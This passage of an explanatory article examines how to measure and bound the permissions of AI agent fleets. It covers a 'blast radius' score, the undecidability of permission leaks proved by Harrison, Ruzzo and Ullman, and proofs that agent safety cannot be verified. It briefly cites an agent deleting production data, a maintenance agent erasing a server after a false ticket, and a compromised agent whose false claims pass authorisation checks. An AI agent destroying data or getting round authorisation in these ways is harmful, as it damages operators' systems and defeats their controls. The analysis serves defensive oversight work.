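| Both in Finance, in different units | 2 | 1.75 ÷ 32 = 0.055 |
| Finance and Engineering | 1 | 1.75 ÷ 8 = 0.219 |
| Finance and Legal | 0 | 1.75 ÷ 2 = 0.875 |

A finance agent in the example can write to the company's wire transfers and to a queue of signing approvals. Both are in Finance, so the largest blast radius among its own permissions is 0.055. An engineering agent reads the queue and can also read a release manifest, the record of what goes into a software release. The finance agent may influence the engineering agent through the queue, so the finance agent's effective blast radius rises fourfold to 0.219.

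Parisel sets the maximum for any agent in the example at 0.5, so both agents pass, but the pair fails another test. An approval in the queue can give the engineering agent access to the manifest, so the finance agent can both approve that access and influence the agent that uses it. Least autonomy forbids this combination if the link between the agents is significant. The link is significant if the blast radius between something the finance agent can write and something the engineering agent can read reaches a threshold, which Parisel sets at 0.219 in the example. The blast radius between the wire transfers and the release manifest just reaches it. Two agents that worked only within Finance could have the same combination and pass. Least autonomy also requires the operator to authorise every significant link. In effect, it combines a maximum score with a ceiling that applies only to links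 that reach the threshold.

The formula measures how widely an agent's permissions are spread, not how much damage they could do. An agent that can read and delete a single database has a blast radius of zero, because both actions affect the same resource. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production data would also have scored zero if it could have reached only that database. Parisel acknowledges this gap and leaves a measure of severity to later work.

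The theory has been illustrated with ten invented agents but not tested in the field, so nobody knows how many real dangers it would find or how many harmless links it would flag. False alarms could be a serious problem, because twenty agents that can all read and write on one message board have 380 possible links between them (20 × 19).

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) supports this concern. In its experiments on invented tasks, the safety of a group of agents depended not only on who could communicate with whom, but also on which requests had valid authorisation, which actions the agents proposed and which ones their tools carried out. Checking the authorisation for every action blocked invalid requests, but a compromised agent allowed to sign requests could still make false claims that passed the check.

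### Can anyone check every chain of permissions?

Parisel's method examines current permissions, but a fleet's permissions can change as agents create other agents, pass on access or gain new tools. An operator will want to know whether any series of permitted changes could give an agent a permission it should never have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no general procedure can answer that question for every permission system.

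They represent a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other resource. Each cell lists that user or program's rights over that resource. Commands can check for certain rights and then change the table. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. Other commands can remove rights or add and delete rows and columns. A right "leaks" if some series of commands can put it into a cell that didn't contain it. Any sharing of a file counts as a leak, so a leak isn't necessarily harmful. The operator has to ask whether a right can reach someone untrustworthy.

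Sometimes the answer is easy. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li) gives an example in which Alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read. Only one command can grant that right, and only someone who already has the right can use the command, so nobody will ever get it. But the right to own a file leaks immediately, because anyone can create a file and become its owner.

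No procedure can determine in every case whether a right can leak, because the commands can imitate any computer program. Harrison and colleagues show how a chain of rows can represent a computer's memory, with rights recording the contents of each part. They arrange the commands so that one particular right leaks if and only if the program reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will do that, so the same is true of leaks. Tripunitara and Li found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper but confirmed this result.

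Despite the proof, one can still show that a particular system is safe, and several restrictions make the question answerable in general. One is to let each command make only a single change to the table. Harrison and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since a command couldn't both create a file and make its creator the owner. Another is to forbid new users, programs and files. A procedure can then always find the answer, but it may take impractically long on a large system.

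Other systems are practical to check because their designers fixed the rules for sharing. Li and Tripunitara give a method for one well-known set of rules in which owners control access, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*. Its running time grows with the cube of the system's size, so a system twice as large takes about eight times as long to check. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a system from 1976 for which doubling the size only doubles the checking time.

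An operator can avoid the hardest cases by not letting agents create other agents, grant permissions or install tools. If the table never changes, the operator can look up who holds a right. But knowing who holds a right doesn't tell the operator what one agent can get another to do. When the maintenance agent erases a server because of a false ticket, it uses its own permission, which the support agent never acquires. Harrison and colleagues can represent one program reading a file through another by briefly granting the right and then removing it, but someone has to know about that route and include it in the table.

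Predicting behaviour is harder still when agents can write and run code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no procedure can determine, for every such agent, whether it will run a program that does the same thing as a known dangerous one. A list of approved tools doesn't solve this if one of them runs arbitrary code, because the agent can pass the dangerous program to that tool as data.

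Real agents have limited memory and running time, so the question is answerable in principle. But if an agent's memory has 100 entries with two possible values each, a tester who can only observe its responses may have to check more than 10³⁰ situations. Franco and Gershenson also conclude that agents that are each provably safe alone can be unsafe together.

The researchers constructed these worst cases to defeat any general test. An operator with five agents, fixed permissions and no tool that runs arbitrary code can still list everything each agent can write and check which other agents read it.
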